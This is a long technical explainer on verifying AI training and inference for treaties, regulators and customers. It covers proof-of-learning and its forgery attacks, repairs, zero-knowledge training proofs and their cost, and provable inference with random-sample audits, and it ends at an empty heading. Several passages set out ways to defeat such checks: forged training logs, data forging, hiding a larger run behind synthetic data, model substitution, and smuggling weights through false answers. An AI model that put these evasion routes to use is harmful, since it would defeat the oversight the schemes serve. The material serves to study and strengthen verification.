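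A provably secure version of the protocol would need answers to two open questions. The first is how much noise the verifier should tolerate. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts them, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the chips, the software and the stage of training. The second is whether knowing the finished weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid path to them. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning better, and suggested relying more on cryptographic commitments meanwhile.

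They also offered a practical patch that scales the tolerance to the size of the move, so the error has to be smaller than both the move in the log and the move in the re-run. In the example above, the log shows a move of 0.0013 while the re-run barely moves, so the error is larger than the re-run's move and the verifier rejects the log. This stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues could not show that it would stop future ones.

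### A forger who really did train the model

These attacks assume a thief who has a finished model and wants to avoid paying for its training. A developer under a treaty, by contrast, did train the model and wants to hide how much computing it used or what data went in. It has every genuine checkpoint and all of the data, so it has to invent only the parts of the record that would reveal what it is hiding.

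The original security goal, that forging a training record should take at least as many resources as training, would not be enough in this case even if someone proved it. It would remove a thief's incentive to forge, but a state that wanted to conceal a forbidden run might willingly spend those resources twice. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, does not depend on whether cheating is worthwhile.

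Some policy proposals have nevertheless relied on proof-of-learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data to developers, and uses the protocol to check that a developer trained on nothing else. A developer might, for example, train first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's. A complete log from a random start to the finished model would rule this out if every segment had to match exactly when rerun, but allowing a tolerance could let some other training go undetected. The proposal warns that developers might submit fake logs, and leaves it to the trust to design checks that catch them. It also notes that companies may not want to hand over their weights.

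### Repairs that remove the noise

Srivastava and colleagues sought to remove the tolerance by making two different chips produce identical weights. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate result, which removes most differences between chips. Rounding can fail when a value falls close to the boundary. If one chip gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, they round to 0 and 1, and the two runs diverge. So the trainer also records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

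The auditor can't copy every rounding choice, though. Suppose the trainer's chip gets 1.0001 and rounds down to 1, while the auditor's chip gets 0.9999. If the auditor also rounded down, it would get 0 instead of 1. The trainer therefore records its choice only for values near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, and the auditor rounds all others normally. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to match complete training runs and fine-tuning exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and the language model GPT-2 (117 million).

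Once the weights match exactly, the two parties can compare hashes. Each hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and if the roots differ, they work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 780 checkpoints, that takes about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to re-run only the stretch of training that leads up to that checkpoint to see who is wrong. Because the parties don't have to keep full copies of the weights, they need less than 1/140 of the storage of a proof-of-learning log that saves the weights at every step.

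Exact matching answers the objection about tolerance, since an invented checkpoint now has to be identical to what training would have produced. The scheme best suits a customer who suspects a training company, because the auditor repeats the entire run. A treaty verifier would probably re-run a random sample of stretches instead, starting from committed checkpoints. Exact matching makes that possible too, but it also slows training, which any plan for a frontier-scale run has to take into account.

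*OVIG* (2026) covers post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, when the owner hands that work to an outside company. Honest runs on different chips give different weights, so the scheme keeps a tolerance but calibrates it to the number of steps the checkers replay at a time. This answers the complaint that one fixed tolerance can't suit every case. The scheme does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state, the running totals that training software keeps alongside the weights.

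### Repairs that test the data

A log with plausible weights may still misstate which data the prover used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this problem for consumers and regulators in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Shavit had earlier proposed a plan for catching large training runs, but left the checking protocol to later work. The paper defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model, and offers two main tools for building one.

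The first requires the prover to commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. This makes it harder to pick a convenient starting point or order of examples afterwards. The second relies on models briefly overfitting, or doing unusually well on examples they have just seen. If a log lists certain examples just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on them. It would not do so on random data used to fill an invented log.

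In their experiments, these checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning then known, including those that needed no training. Like the original claim, this result covers only known attacks. Srivastava and colleagues object that the method works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) and that the overfitting it relies on may not always occur.

In data forging, a developer replaces a batch of forbidden examples in the training log with a permitted batch that gives almost the same update. This could work because different batches can change the weights in nearly the same way. Some researchers concluded that a training log can never show which data a model learned from. However, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can consistently detect existing forgeries by setting the tolerance no higher than the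 error of honest re-runs.

That level is hard to find. An earlier study used a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the error observed on its own hardware, but a verifier with other chips could not assume the same figure. Larger batches, mixed-precision arithmetic (which uses fewer digits for part of the calculation), and swapping only a small fraction of the data all make forgery easier. Developers of large models routinely use large batches and mixed precision, so the result is less reassuring for large models than for small ones.

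### Looking for a theory of forgery

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, addressed the complaint that all of these defences rest on intuition. They use "proof-of-training" for schemes that judge a training log, while ZKBoost and zkLLMPoT each use the phrase for something else. They first showed that the cycle of attack and repair was continuing. An existing scheme judged logs by six statistics, without needing the training data. When they forged a log, it matched the honest log on five of the six and scored better on the sixth.

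They then sorted the forgeries into those that manipulate the training procedure and those that fabricate the data. For the first kind, they proved that an honest log carries more information about its training data than a forged one. The proof assumes that nobody can reach the target model with less computation without using the target itself, and that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than making the update. The original team could only conjecture something close to the second assumption. The theorem makes both assumptions explicit, but the defence still depends on them.

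Their test needs no access to the prover's data:

1. The verifier takes stretches of the logged path and searches for synthetic images that would lead a model along the same path.
2. The verifier trains three new models on those images.
3. The verifier measures how well the new models classify real photographs. An honest path should carry enough information about the real data for the new models to learn from it.

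Chang and colleagues tried this with three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing one honest log with seven forged ones in each of the six cases. With the largest sets of synthetic images, new models trained from the honest log were 1.07 to 1.41 times as accurate as those from the best forgery. With smaller sets, models trained from a forged log were often more accurate, in one case almost twice as accurate.

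The test chooses the best log among rival claimants, which suits an ownership dispute, but a regulator usually has one developer's log and nothing to compare it with. The regulator would need an absolute pass mark, and the narrowest of those margins suggests that setting one would be hard. Chang and colleagues add that most available methods for making synthetic data are for images, and that verifying large language models could be very expensive because of their size.

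### Checking while training is under way

Someone who forges a training record after training ends can use the finished model as a guide. Several recent schemes remove that advantage by checking training as it runs. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor verifies single steps of a language model's training as they happen, mainly to catch backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This addresses the objection that a prover can construct the whole record backwards from the finished model, provided that the auditor is present from the start.

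Scale remains a problem for the newer work. *SciCheck*, a framework published in November 2026 for checking the integrity of training, reports experiments on networks of about 100,000 to 500,000 weights, smaller than most of those in the 2021 dispute.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) goes furthest in combining logs with cryptography. It assumes that the verifier has the complete starting state of the run, and that neither the trainer nor the program beside it that produces the proof can be trusted. The scheme is designed so that the verifier needs to trust only some hashing steps, which take little compute, and not the compute-heavy training. The attacker has full user-level control of the training script, data, memory and storage, which describes a dishonest customer or employee on someone else's machine fairly well. A company or state that owns the data centre can also change the operating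 system and the chips, so a verifier checking such an owner would need some other reason to believe that the hashing steps ran as described.

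## Zero-knowledge proofs of training: the systems built and their cost

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the verifier checks a proof that every addition and multiplication was done correctly. This leaves no error tolerance for a forger to exploit, unlike re-running part of the training and accepting a near match. Since 2023, cryptographers have built provers that produce such proofs for image classifiers with about ten million weights and for light fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion. None of the systems in Xia and colleagues' 2026 survey covers the pre-training of a large language model, because proving still takes at least thousands of times as much computing as training.

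### One training step as a set of equations

Take a model with a single weight, w = 1.5, that multiplies its input by w. The training example has the input x = 2 and the right answer y = 2. One training step then has three phases:

1. Forward pass: the model predicts p = w·x = 3.
2. Backward pass: the error is e = p − y = 1, and the gradient, which measures how the error responds to the weight, is g = e·x = 2.
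3. Update: with a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is w′ = w − 0.1·g = 1.3.

Every line is an equation made of additions and multiplications. The prover commits to the example, both weights and the intermediate values, then proves that they satisfy the equations. The proof of the next step starts from the commitment to w′, so the steps form a chain from the initial weights to the finished model.

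Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 is 13, and −3 is the same as 94. Results never need rounding, and the random tests in sumcheck still catch false claims.

A large model has billions of weights and far more intermediate values, and the prover has to account for all of them. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one light fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

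### Why matrix products are cheap to check

Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the prover claims that A·B = C, where

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

To check a claim that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector, such as r = (2, 5). It multiplies B by r to get (40, 54), then multiplies A by that result to get (148, 336). Multiplying C by r also gives (148, 336), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, C times r would have been (148, 341), and the verifier would have rejected the claim. This is Freivalds' check, from the 1970s. With random numbers from a large field, a wrong product almost never passes. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 69 billion products of numbers, and the check takes about 50 million.

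In a zero-knowledge proof the verifier can't see the matrices, so the two parties run sumcheck on committed versions, treating each entry of C as a sum of products. At the end, the prover opens only one value from each matrix. Xia and colleagues note that the prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices.

Proving time depends heavily on the method. *zkVC* (2025) gives the example of a small matrix product, about 8 million multiplications, which a common proof scheme can take about three minutes to prove on a 16-core processor.

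### Why activations need lookup tables

Between the matrix products, a neural network applies functions that are not sums or products. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Finite fields have no natural division into positive and negative numbers, since −3 modulo 97 is 94, so the prover can't write ReLU directly as a short equation.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) solved this by having the prover commit to two extra numbers for each input: its absolute value and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For an input of −3, these are 3 and 0. The output of ReLU is their product, 0. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same sign bit, so the gradient passes through only for positive inputs. Both steps are now multiplications, provided the prover also shows that the sign bit is 0 or 1 and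 that the absolute value lies in the permitted range.

Smoother functions need a lookup table. Both parties agree on a public table of every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair used in the computation appears in it. To do this, the prover first merges each pair into one number, using a random multiplier from the verifier. Suppose the table's merged entries are 4, 7 and 9, and the computation used 7, 7 and 9. The prover declares how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1 times), and the verifier checks at a random X that

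1/(X+7) + 1/(X+7) + 1/(X+9) = 2/(X+7) + 1/(X+9).

A made-up value of 8 would add 1/(X+8) to the left side, with no matching term on the right, so the two sides could be equal only at a few values of X.

Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, is the hardest of these functions because it involves exponentials over a very wide range. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of 65,536 rows, far too few to cover softmax inputs. It therefore splits each input into five pieces, looks up the exponential of each, and multiplies the results, since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

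These functions can take most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* reports tests of only a forward pass, on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time, while the main matrix products with the model's weights took 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

### The fixed-point gap

GPUs train models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and lets the decimal point move. Provers convert everything to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1,000, 0.1234 becomes 123 and 0.4562 becomes 456. Their product, 56,088, has a scale of a million, so the prover divides it by 1,000 to get 56 with a remainder of 88. The proof has to show that 56,088 = 56 × 1,000 + 88 and that the remainder is between 0 and 999, which takes another lookup. The result represents 0.056, while the GPU would have computed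 about 0.0563.

The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. A coarse scale can also stop learning altogether. At a scale of 1,000, any weight change smaller than 0.0005 rounds to zero, and training makes many changes that small. Finer scales avoid this but need larger tables or more lookups.

Re-runs by Jia and colleagues showed that small differences compound during training. A fixed-point run would probably drift from the GPU's run in the same way, so the proof would cover a model the developer never used. The developer could release the fixed-point model instead, if it performed well enough. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserve the output of small language models, but treat the accuracy of such formats in training as an open question.

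*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead states explicit limits on the error that its approximations may introduce. A proof that the fixed-point steps are exactly right leaves a forger no tolerance to exploit, but a proof that the GPU's weights lie within some distance of the fixed-point weights would bring back the tolerance that defeated proof-of-learning. Proving floating-point arithmetic directly would remove the gap between the GPU's computation and the proven one, and a 2026 design for frontier training attempts this.

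### The systems that prove every step

Sun and colleagues envisioned an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. Both sides agree in advance on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rate, and the company then proves that it trained the network that way on its committed data. The extra commitments for ReLU remove the dependencies between layers, so the prover can stack matching matrices from many layers and steps and prove them together instead of working through the layers in order. For an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, the GPU prover took under a second per step of 64 images.

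Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), also proved the training of a network with 10 million weights, but much more slowly. The preprint gives 22 minutes per step of 16 images, and a later comparison in *zkLLMPoT* gives 882 seconds, plus 218 seconds for commitments. The networks differ, and so do the proofs the verifier receives. Each of Kaizen's proofs also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so one proof covers the whole run to date. It stays at about 1.5 megabytes however long the run, and the verifier checks it in about a tenth of a second.

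The main obstacle is the number of steps. The training runs in the proof-of-learning dispute had 78,000 steps, and proving that many steps in sequence, at 882 seconds each, would take more than two years. Re-execution is much faster. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a step of the same size on the same kind of network in about 6 seconds. But their auditor has to see the training data, which a zero-knowledge proof is designed to keep private.

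VeriLoRA, earlier called zkLoRA, is the most ambitious published system. It covers a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, in which the developer freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. On one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, Liao and colleagues proved a training step in 122 seconds for a 3-billion-weight model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Each step used one example of text, whereas ordinary training steps use many.

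Xia and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote VeriLoRA, reran the system on similar hardware. Proving a step for the 13-billion-parameter model took 45 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 327 seconds with 2,048. Verification took 13 to 47 seconds for that model, compared with less than 4 seconds in the original tests. The survey gives the system's overhead as about 1,000, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model on short texts and 11,100 on long ones.

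Such ratios depend heavily on the speed of ordinary training. The new figures imply that an unproved training step took between 8 and 23 milliseconds. If it had taken a second, perhaps on slower software, the same proofs would have taken only 40 to 250 times as long as the step. Anyone quoting an overhead should also give the time of the unproved step.

The table lists what the builders reported. The times exclude separate commitments to a model's weights. They aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, number formats and input lengths.

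| System | What the proof covers | Model and hardware | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Every training step | 10 million weights, 64 images a step; GPU | Under 1 second a step |
| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step, in one chained proof | 10 million weights, 16 images a step | 882 seconds a step |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Every LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion weights, one text a step; one A100 | 122–249 seconds a step |
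| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Every LoRA step, folded into one proof | Model size not reported; two to four 80 GB GPUs | 17–31 seconds a step |
| VeriDP (2026) | Privacy protections in every step | Up to 11 million weights; one processor core | 0.3–8.5 seconds an example |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score | 1.1 to 13 billion weights; one A100 | 41–131 seconds for a 512-token text |

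### The 5×10⁵ estimate and a $50 trillion bill

Baker and colleagues estimate that a proof takes about 5×10⁵ times as much computing as the work it covers. Of the systems above, Kaizen comes closest to that ratio. A training step on 16 small images, with a network of the type Kaizen uses, takes roughly 15 billion operations, which a modern GPU can do in a millisecond or two. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove the step, so if the GPU takes two milliseconds, the overhead is about 4.4×10⁵. The estimate is therefore reasonable for proofs of full training like Kaizen's, but it is about 45 times the highest ratio that Xia and colleagues measured for LoRA.

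Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the developer proves all of it at that overhead. The bill is

$10⁸ × 5×10⁵ = $5×10¹³,

or $50 trillion, more than the United States economy produces in a year. At the LoRA ratios, the bill would be between $500 billion and $1.1 trillion.

The lower range is probably too optimistic for pre-training. In LoRA the original weights never change, so the prover can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. Pre-training changes every weight at every step, so a naive proof would need a new commitment after each step. The system in *zkLLMPoT* takes 124 to 142 seconds on one A100 to commit to a billion weights. At that rate, one A100 would need about a day and a half for each commitment to a model with a trillion weights. Many chips could share the work, and other commitment schemes may be faster, but the LoRA ratios don't include the compute for these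 repeated commitments.

The $50 trillion figure assumes that the developer proves every step. At the same overhead, a developer who set aside a tenth of the run's budget for proofs could prove about one five-millionth of the work, chosen at random. The developer would still have to commit to everything during training. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that does this, but it checks the samples by re-running them in trusted hardware instead of proving them. It slows training by 11 to 36 percent and, for a 14-billion-weight model, stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples.

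It is uncertain how quickly the overhead will fall. Designers of special-purpose chips report generating proofs hundreds of times faster than ordinary processors, but Xia and colleagues found that only three of the twenty accelerators they reviewed had been tested on a neural network. Speeding up one part of a prover often makes another part the bottleneck. One GPU system made its sumcheck eight times faster, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times faster. Xia and colleagues also made four improvements to an existing prover for language models, which cut its proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Number formats that suit both GPUs and proofs look more promising, because the ordinary run could then produce most of the values the proof needs.

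*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, still treats efficient validation of training as an open research question. Training takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the finished model and uses far more data, so even a small overhead per operation adds a lot of work in total.

### Certifying the result instead of the steps

A proof can avoid the cost of the steps by covering something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* sets out the procedure in this order:

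1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error on biomedical text, and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those texts, and the auditor accepts if it is in range.

The order matters because a developer who knew the texts first could tune the model to them. The auditor can choose other measures, such as the difference in error between two groups of people, the error on one particular text (an unusually low error suggests the model memorised that text), or performance on requests the model should refuse. A proof takes a minute or two to generate, and the auditor checks it in under half a second.

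These timings are estimates, added up from separate tests of the main operations on made-up numbers rather than measured on a complete proof of a real model. The system also proves the score of a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, rather than the original weights. The developer knows what kind of text to expect, so it could train the model to do well on that kind.

VeriDP proves that each training step limited the influence of any single example and added the declared amount of random noise. Together, these measures protect the privacy of the people whose data the developer used. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of only about 100-fold on networks of 17 and 513 weights, but the largest model reported for VeriDP has 11 million weights.

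*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that skips the training steps and shows that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This suits simple models whose training problem has a single best answer. Near that answer, small changes to the weights barely change the error, and a short proof can confirm this. Large neural networks have many good solutions, so closeness to a single best one is hard to define. The proof also doesn't show how many operations the training used, so it would not help enforce a limit on computing.

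### What free proofs would leave out

Even if proofs took no computation, the verifier would still have to trust the committed data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties the data to a manifest of sources, licences and usage limits, and the proof shows that training followed the manifest. But the developer writes the manifest, so the proof is still valid if it lists a scraped novel as public-domain text.

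Committing to the data is still useful. Balan and colleagues point out that a developer could then privately compute the answer to an auditor's question about the data and prove that the answer is correct. For instance, an auditor could learn whether the dataset contained a particular book without seeing anything else in it.

Data can also hide another training run. A developer could secretly train a model above a treaty's limit, have it write billions of pages of text, and commit those pages as the dataset for a much smaller declared run. The proof of the smaller run would be complete and correct, but much of the smaller model's ability would come from computation that the verifier never counted. VeriLoRA has a similar gap because it takes the frozen base model as given.

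Undeclared runs would also stay hidden, including failed attempts and experiments that shaped the declared run. A limit on a single run might permit these, but a limit on a developer's total computing would not.

Developers may object even to free proofs. Balan and colleagues note that a proof of training keeps the data and weights private but not the training method, which is part of the public statement that the proof verifies. Companies often treat that method as a trade secret, so a rival government could learn from a proof what it would otherwise have to steal.

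## FlashProve: proving which model gave an answer

Proofs about a finished model are much easier to produce than proofs about training, because the weights no longer change and the developer can commit to them once. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a given answer. It uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, compared with thousands of times for the published proofs of fine-tuning. At that ratio, a regulator could audit a random sample of a company's answers using about a thousandth of the company's computing. The audit works only if the regulator has a complete list of the answers.

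Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for a model over the internet can't check which model replied. A routing service might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the text on its way out. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, since the model they tested may not be the one the public gets.

### One commitment, then a proof for each request

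FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment, which the client downloads once (about 6.5 megabytes).
2. The client sends a request and receives an answer as usual.
3. The provider's GPU then produces a proof for that request and answer, usually in a batch with others.
4. The client checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using the commitment, the request and the answer. The client never sees the weights.

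The proof has the general form "I know w such that f(w) = x", where w is the set of weights and x is the commitment together with the request and the answer. The function f checks that the weights match the commitment and that running the model on the request gives the stated answer. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, which the prover handles with the same kind of shortcuts as in proofs of training.

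The first step, the commitment, took about 39 minutes for the model Anthropic tested and covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). That is about a seventh of a millisecond per request. A developer who needed a new commitment after each of 100,000 training steps would spend more than seven years on commitments alone.

A commitment is only a fingerprint, so somebody has to connect it to a model that people care about. An evaluator could do this by demanding proofs during a safety test and publishing the results with the commitment. Customers who later received proofs against the same commitment would know that their answers came from the tested weights.

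### Speed and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only some of its weights, about 17 billion. The prover's work grows with the 17 billion, not the 400 billion. The prover also loads the weights from the host computer's memory one segment at a time, so it needs only one H100 chip, plus about 290 gigabytes of host memory.

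The table combines figures from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest text per request | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | about 110 tokens a second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | about 17 tokens a second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes |
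| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts the whole window, including the question. We can tell this because a batch of 24 requests with 1,024-token windows takes about 221 seconds, which is 111 tokens a second. For example, a request with a 900-token question and a 100-token answer counts as 1,000 tokens. A client waits about a minute for a single proof, or nearly four minutes for a batch.

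Anthropic's baseline was the same model running on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers in vLLM, a common program for serving models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the ratio as a comparison with prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. GPUs read many tokens at once but write them one at a time, so the ratio is probably lower for a service that mostly writes long answers. Even so, a company serving customers with 1,000 GPUs would need tens of thousands more to prove every answer.

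The best systems of 2024 were far slower. zkLLM, from the group that built zkDL, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight language model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per request in a batch, for a model that uses 17 billion weights per token. The two tests used different chips and text lengths, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the improvement. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* estimated, based on zkLLM, that such proofs were thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

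The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve proves 1,000 Maverick tokens in about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times faster, though part of the difference may come from hardware.

The 1,024-token limit is so short that a single long document would exceed it, but it doesn't seem to be fundamental. In August 2026 a startup called Attestable announced alpha results for a 31-billion-weight model with a 16,000-token window, running at 53 tokens a second on one H100. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had published nothing that outsiders could re-run.

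### The model in the proof and the model on the server

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while most services run models in floating-point arithmetic. The two versions usually agree, but they can choose different tokens when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. If the server scores "however" at 12.3401 and "but" at 12.3399, slightly different rounding could reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one reversal can change the rest of the answer.

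An honest provider then can't prove an answer that its own model gave. Song argues that this is a more basic problem than cost. The failure also leaks information, because whether a proof is possible depends on calculations that the provider wanted to keep secret. The larger worry for an auditor is that if honest providers fail to prove one answer in a hundred, a dishonest one can falsify one in a hundred and blame rounding.

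A provider could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version. Anthropic's tests used publicly available 4-bit weights for Maverick, so this is realistic, but companies that prefer other formats would have to change how they serve their models.

The rule for choosing each token raises a similar difficulty. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so each request has exactly one correct answer and the claim is simple to state and prove. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why even greedy decoding gives varying results on commercial services. Most services instead draw tokens at random, weighted by their scores. A proof has to cover the random draw too, because otherwise the provider could generate many valid answers and pick whichever it liked, perhaps to pass a hidden message through the choice of words.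 In Song's design, the provider commits to the sampling rule and its secret key in advance.

### Checking a random sample

Proving every answer would take too much computation, but an auditor can learn a lot from proofs of a few. Suppose each day the provider puts every request and answer into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The auditor then picks requests at random, and the provider has to prove the answers it committed to. If it can't prove one, the auditor treats that answer as false.

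Let p be the chance that the auditor picks any particular request, and n the number of false answers. One false answer escapes with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes each choice independently, all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the provider sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs. Each proof takes 94 times as much computing as the answer it covers, so the provider can prove a fraction p = 0.001/94 of its answers, or one in 94,000. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false answer, (1 − p)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, so n is about 3/p, or 282,000 false answers.

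| False answers | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 65,000 | 50% |
| 282,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.998% |

For a service that answers a billion requests a month, 282,000 is about one answer in 3,500. The auditor would receive about 10,600 proofs, or 200 gigabytes, and could check them all in 62 hours on one processor thread. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its traffic, the sample would include about 100 of those answers on average. Proofs are therefore no longer too expensive to use against this kind of cheating.

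Checking for substitution takes proportionally much more computing for small customers. Someone who suspects a routing service of substituting a cheaper model 10 percent of the time needs about 30 proofs for a 95 percent chance of catching it, however many requests they have made. Thirty proofs take as much computing as 2,820 requests. That is about 0.3 percent of the computing used for a customer's million requests, but almost three times the computing used for 1,000.

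In the summer of 2026, a reader of Plan A made the same argument in an online discussion to challenge the plan's warning about how much computation zero-knowledge proofs need. One of the people behind the plan conceded that they had assumed the prover would need to prove every token, and hadn't considered that a verifier could choose a few afterwards.

They then raised the problem of earlier text, which specialists had told them could multiply the work of proving by another 10,000. The reader suggested that at every step the provider could publish hashes of the model's stored intermediate results (its keys and values), so that a proof would cover only one step.

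While working out how to stop a data centre from using false answers to smuggle out data for a secret training run, the reader found a mistake in their own estimate. They had assumed that each false step could carry only one token, a few bytes, so only a few gigabytes would escape before detection became likely. But a false step could also carry made-up keys and values, about 30 kilobytes of them for one large model, which raises the total to tens of terabytes.

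The reader still thought this was tolerable. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so tens of terabytes could carry a full set of weight changes a few dozen times. Ordinary training across many machines exchanges updates far more often than that. But some methods synchronise rarely and compress their updates more than a hundredfold, so this amount is harder to tolerate than it first seems.

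FlashProve avoids part of this difficulty because it proves a whole request at once. The proof covers the earlier text only once, however long the answer is, and the ratio of 94 already includes it. A false answer could carry only its own tokens, at most about two kilobytes in a window of 1,024 tokens, so 282,000 false answers would carry less than a gigabyte. It is unclear whether the ratio holds for much longer texts. AI agents also repeatedly send the same growing conversation to a model, and services save computing by reusing the results for the earlier part. A proof would have to cover that part again or start from a committed copy of the results.

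These calculations assume that the record is complete. A customer can keep a complete record of their own conversations, but under a treaty the provider could leave the false answers out of the Merkle tree, and no sample would include them. The verifier therefore needs an independent record of the traffic from equipment at the site.

### Sampling inside a single answer

Some newer designs also sample randomly within each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree, then opens only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but each check gives a weaker guarantee, so the scheme relies on repeated queries to catch cheating.

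The FlashProve experiments covered an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, and all the attempted forgeries failed. The security argument is partly empirical because it depends on statistical differences between models. Proof-of-learning also withstood the forgeries its designers tried, but other researchers later found ones that worked.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to prove the floating-point calculation that the server actually ran. The provider records the inputs and outputs of each operation during normal service. It later proves a random sample of those operations, allowing each one only the rounding error that the hardware should produce. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors can't accumulate across the calculation.

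The same formula applies here. If a share σ of the calculation is false and the prover has to prove k random pieces, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half, the chance that 105 samples all miss is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The margin is this large because a cheating provider can generate its own samples and keep trying until it gets a lucky set. After 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would still be about 2⁻⁴¹. The design samples three groups of operations separately, so it needs 315 samples in all.

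With a threshold of one half, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or of the tokens, in every answer and always pass. Song considers this acceptable because the aim is to catch providers who cut costs by using smaller models or skipping layers, which usually affects most of the calculation. A treaty verifier worried about smuggled data would need a much lower threshold. Lowering it to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

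FlashProve-Next is also much slower so far. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a smaller sample of 153. The answer was short, so the result is weak evidence of how much GPU time proofs would take at scale.

### Faults in the proof software

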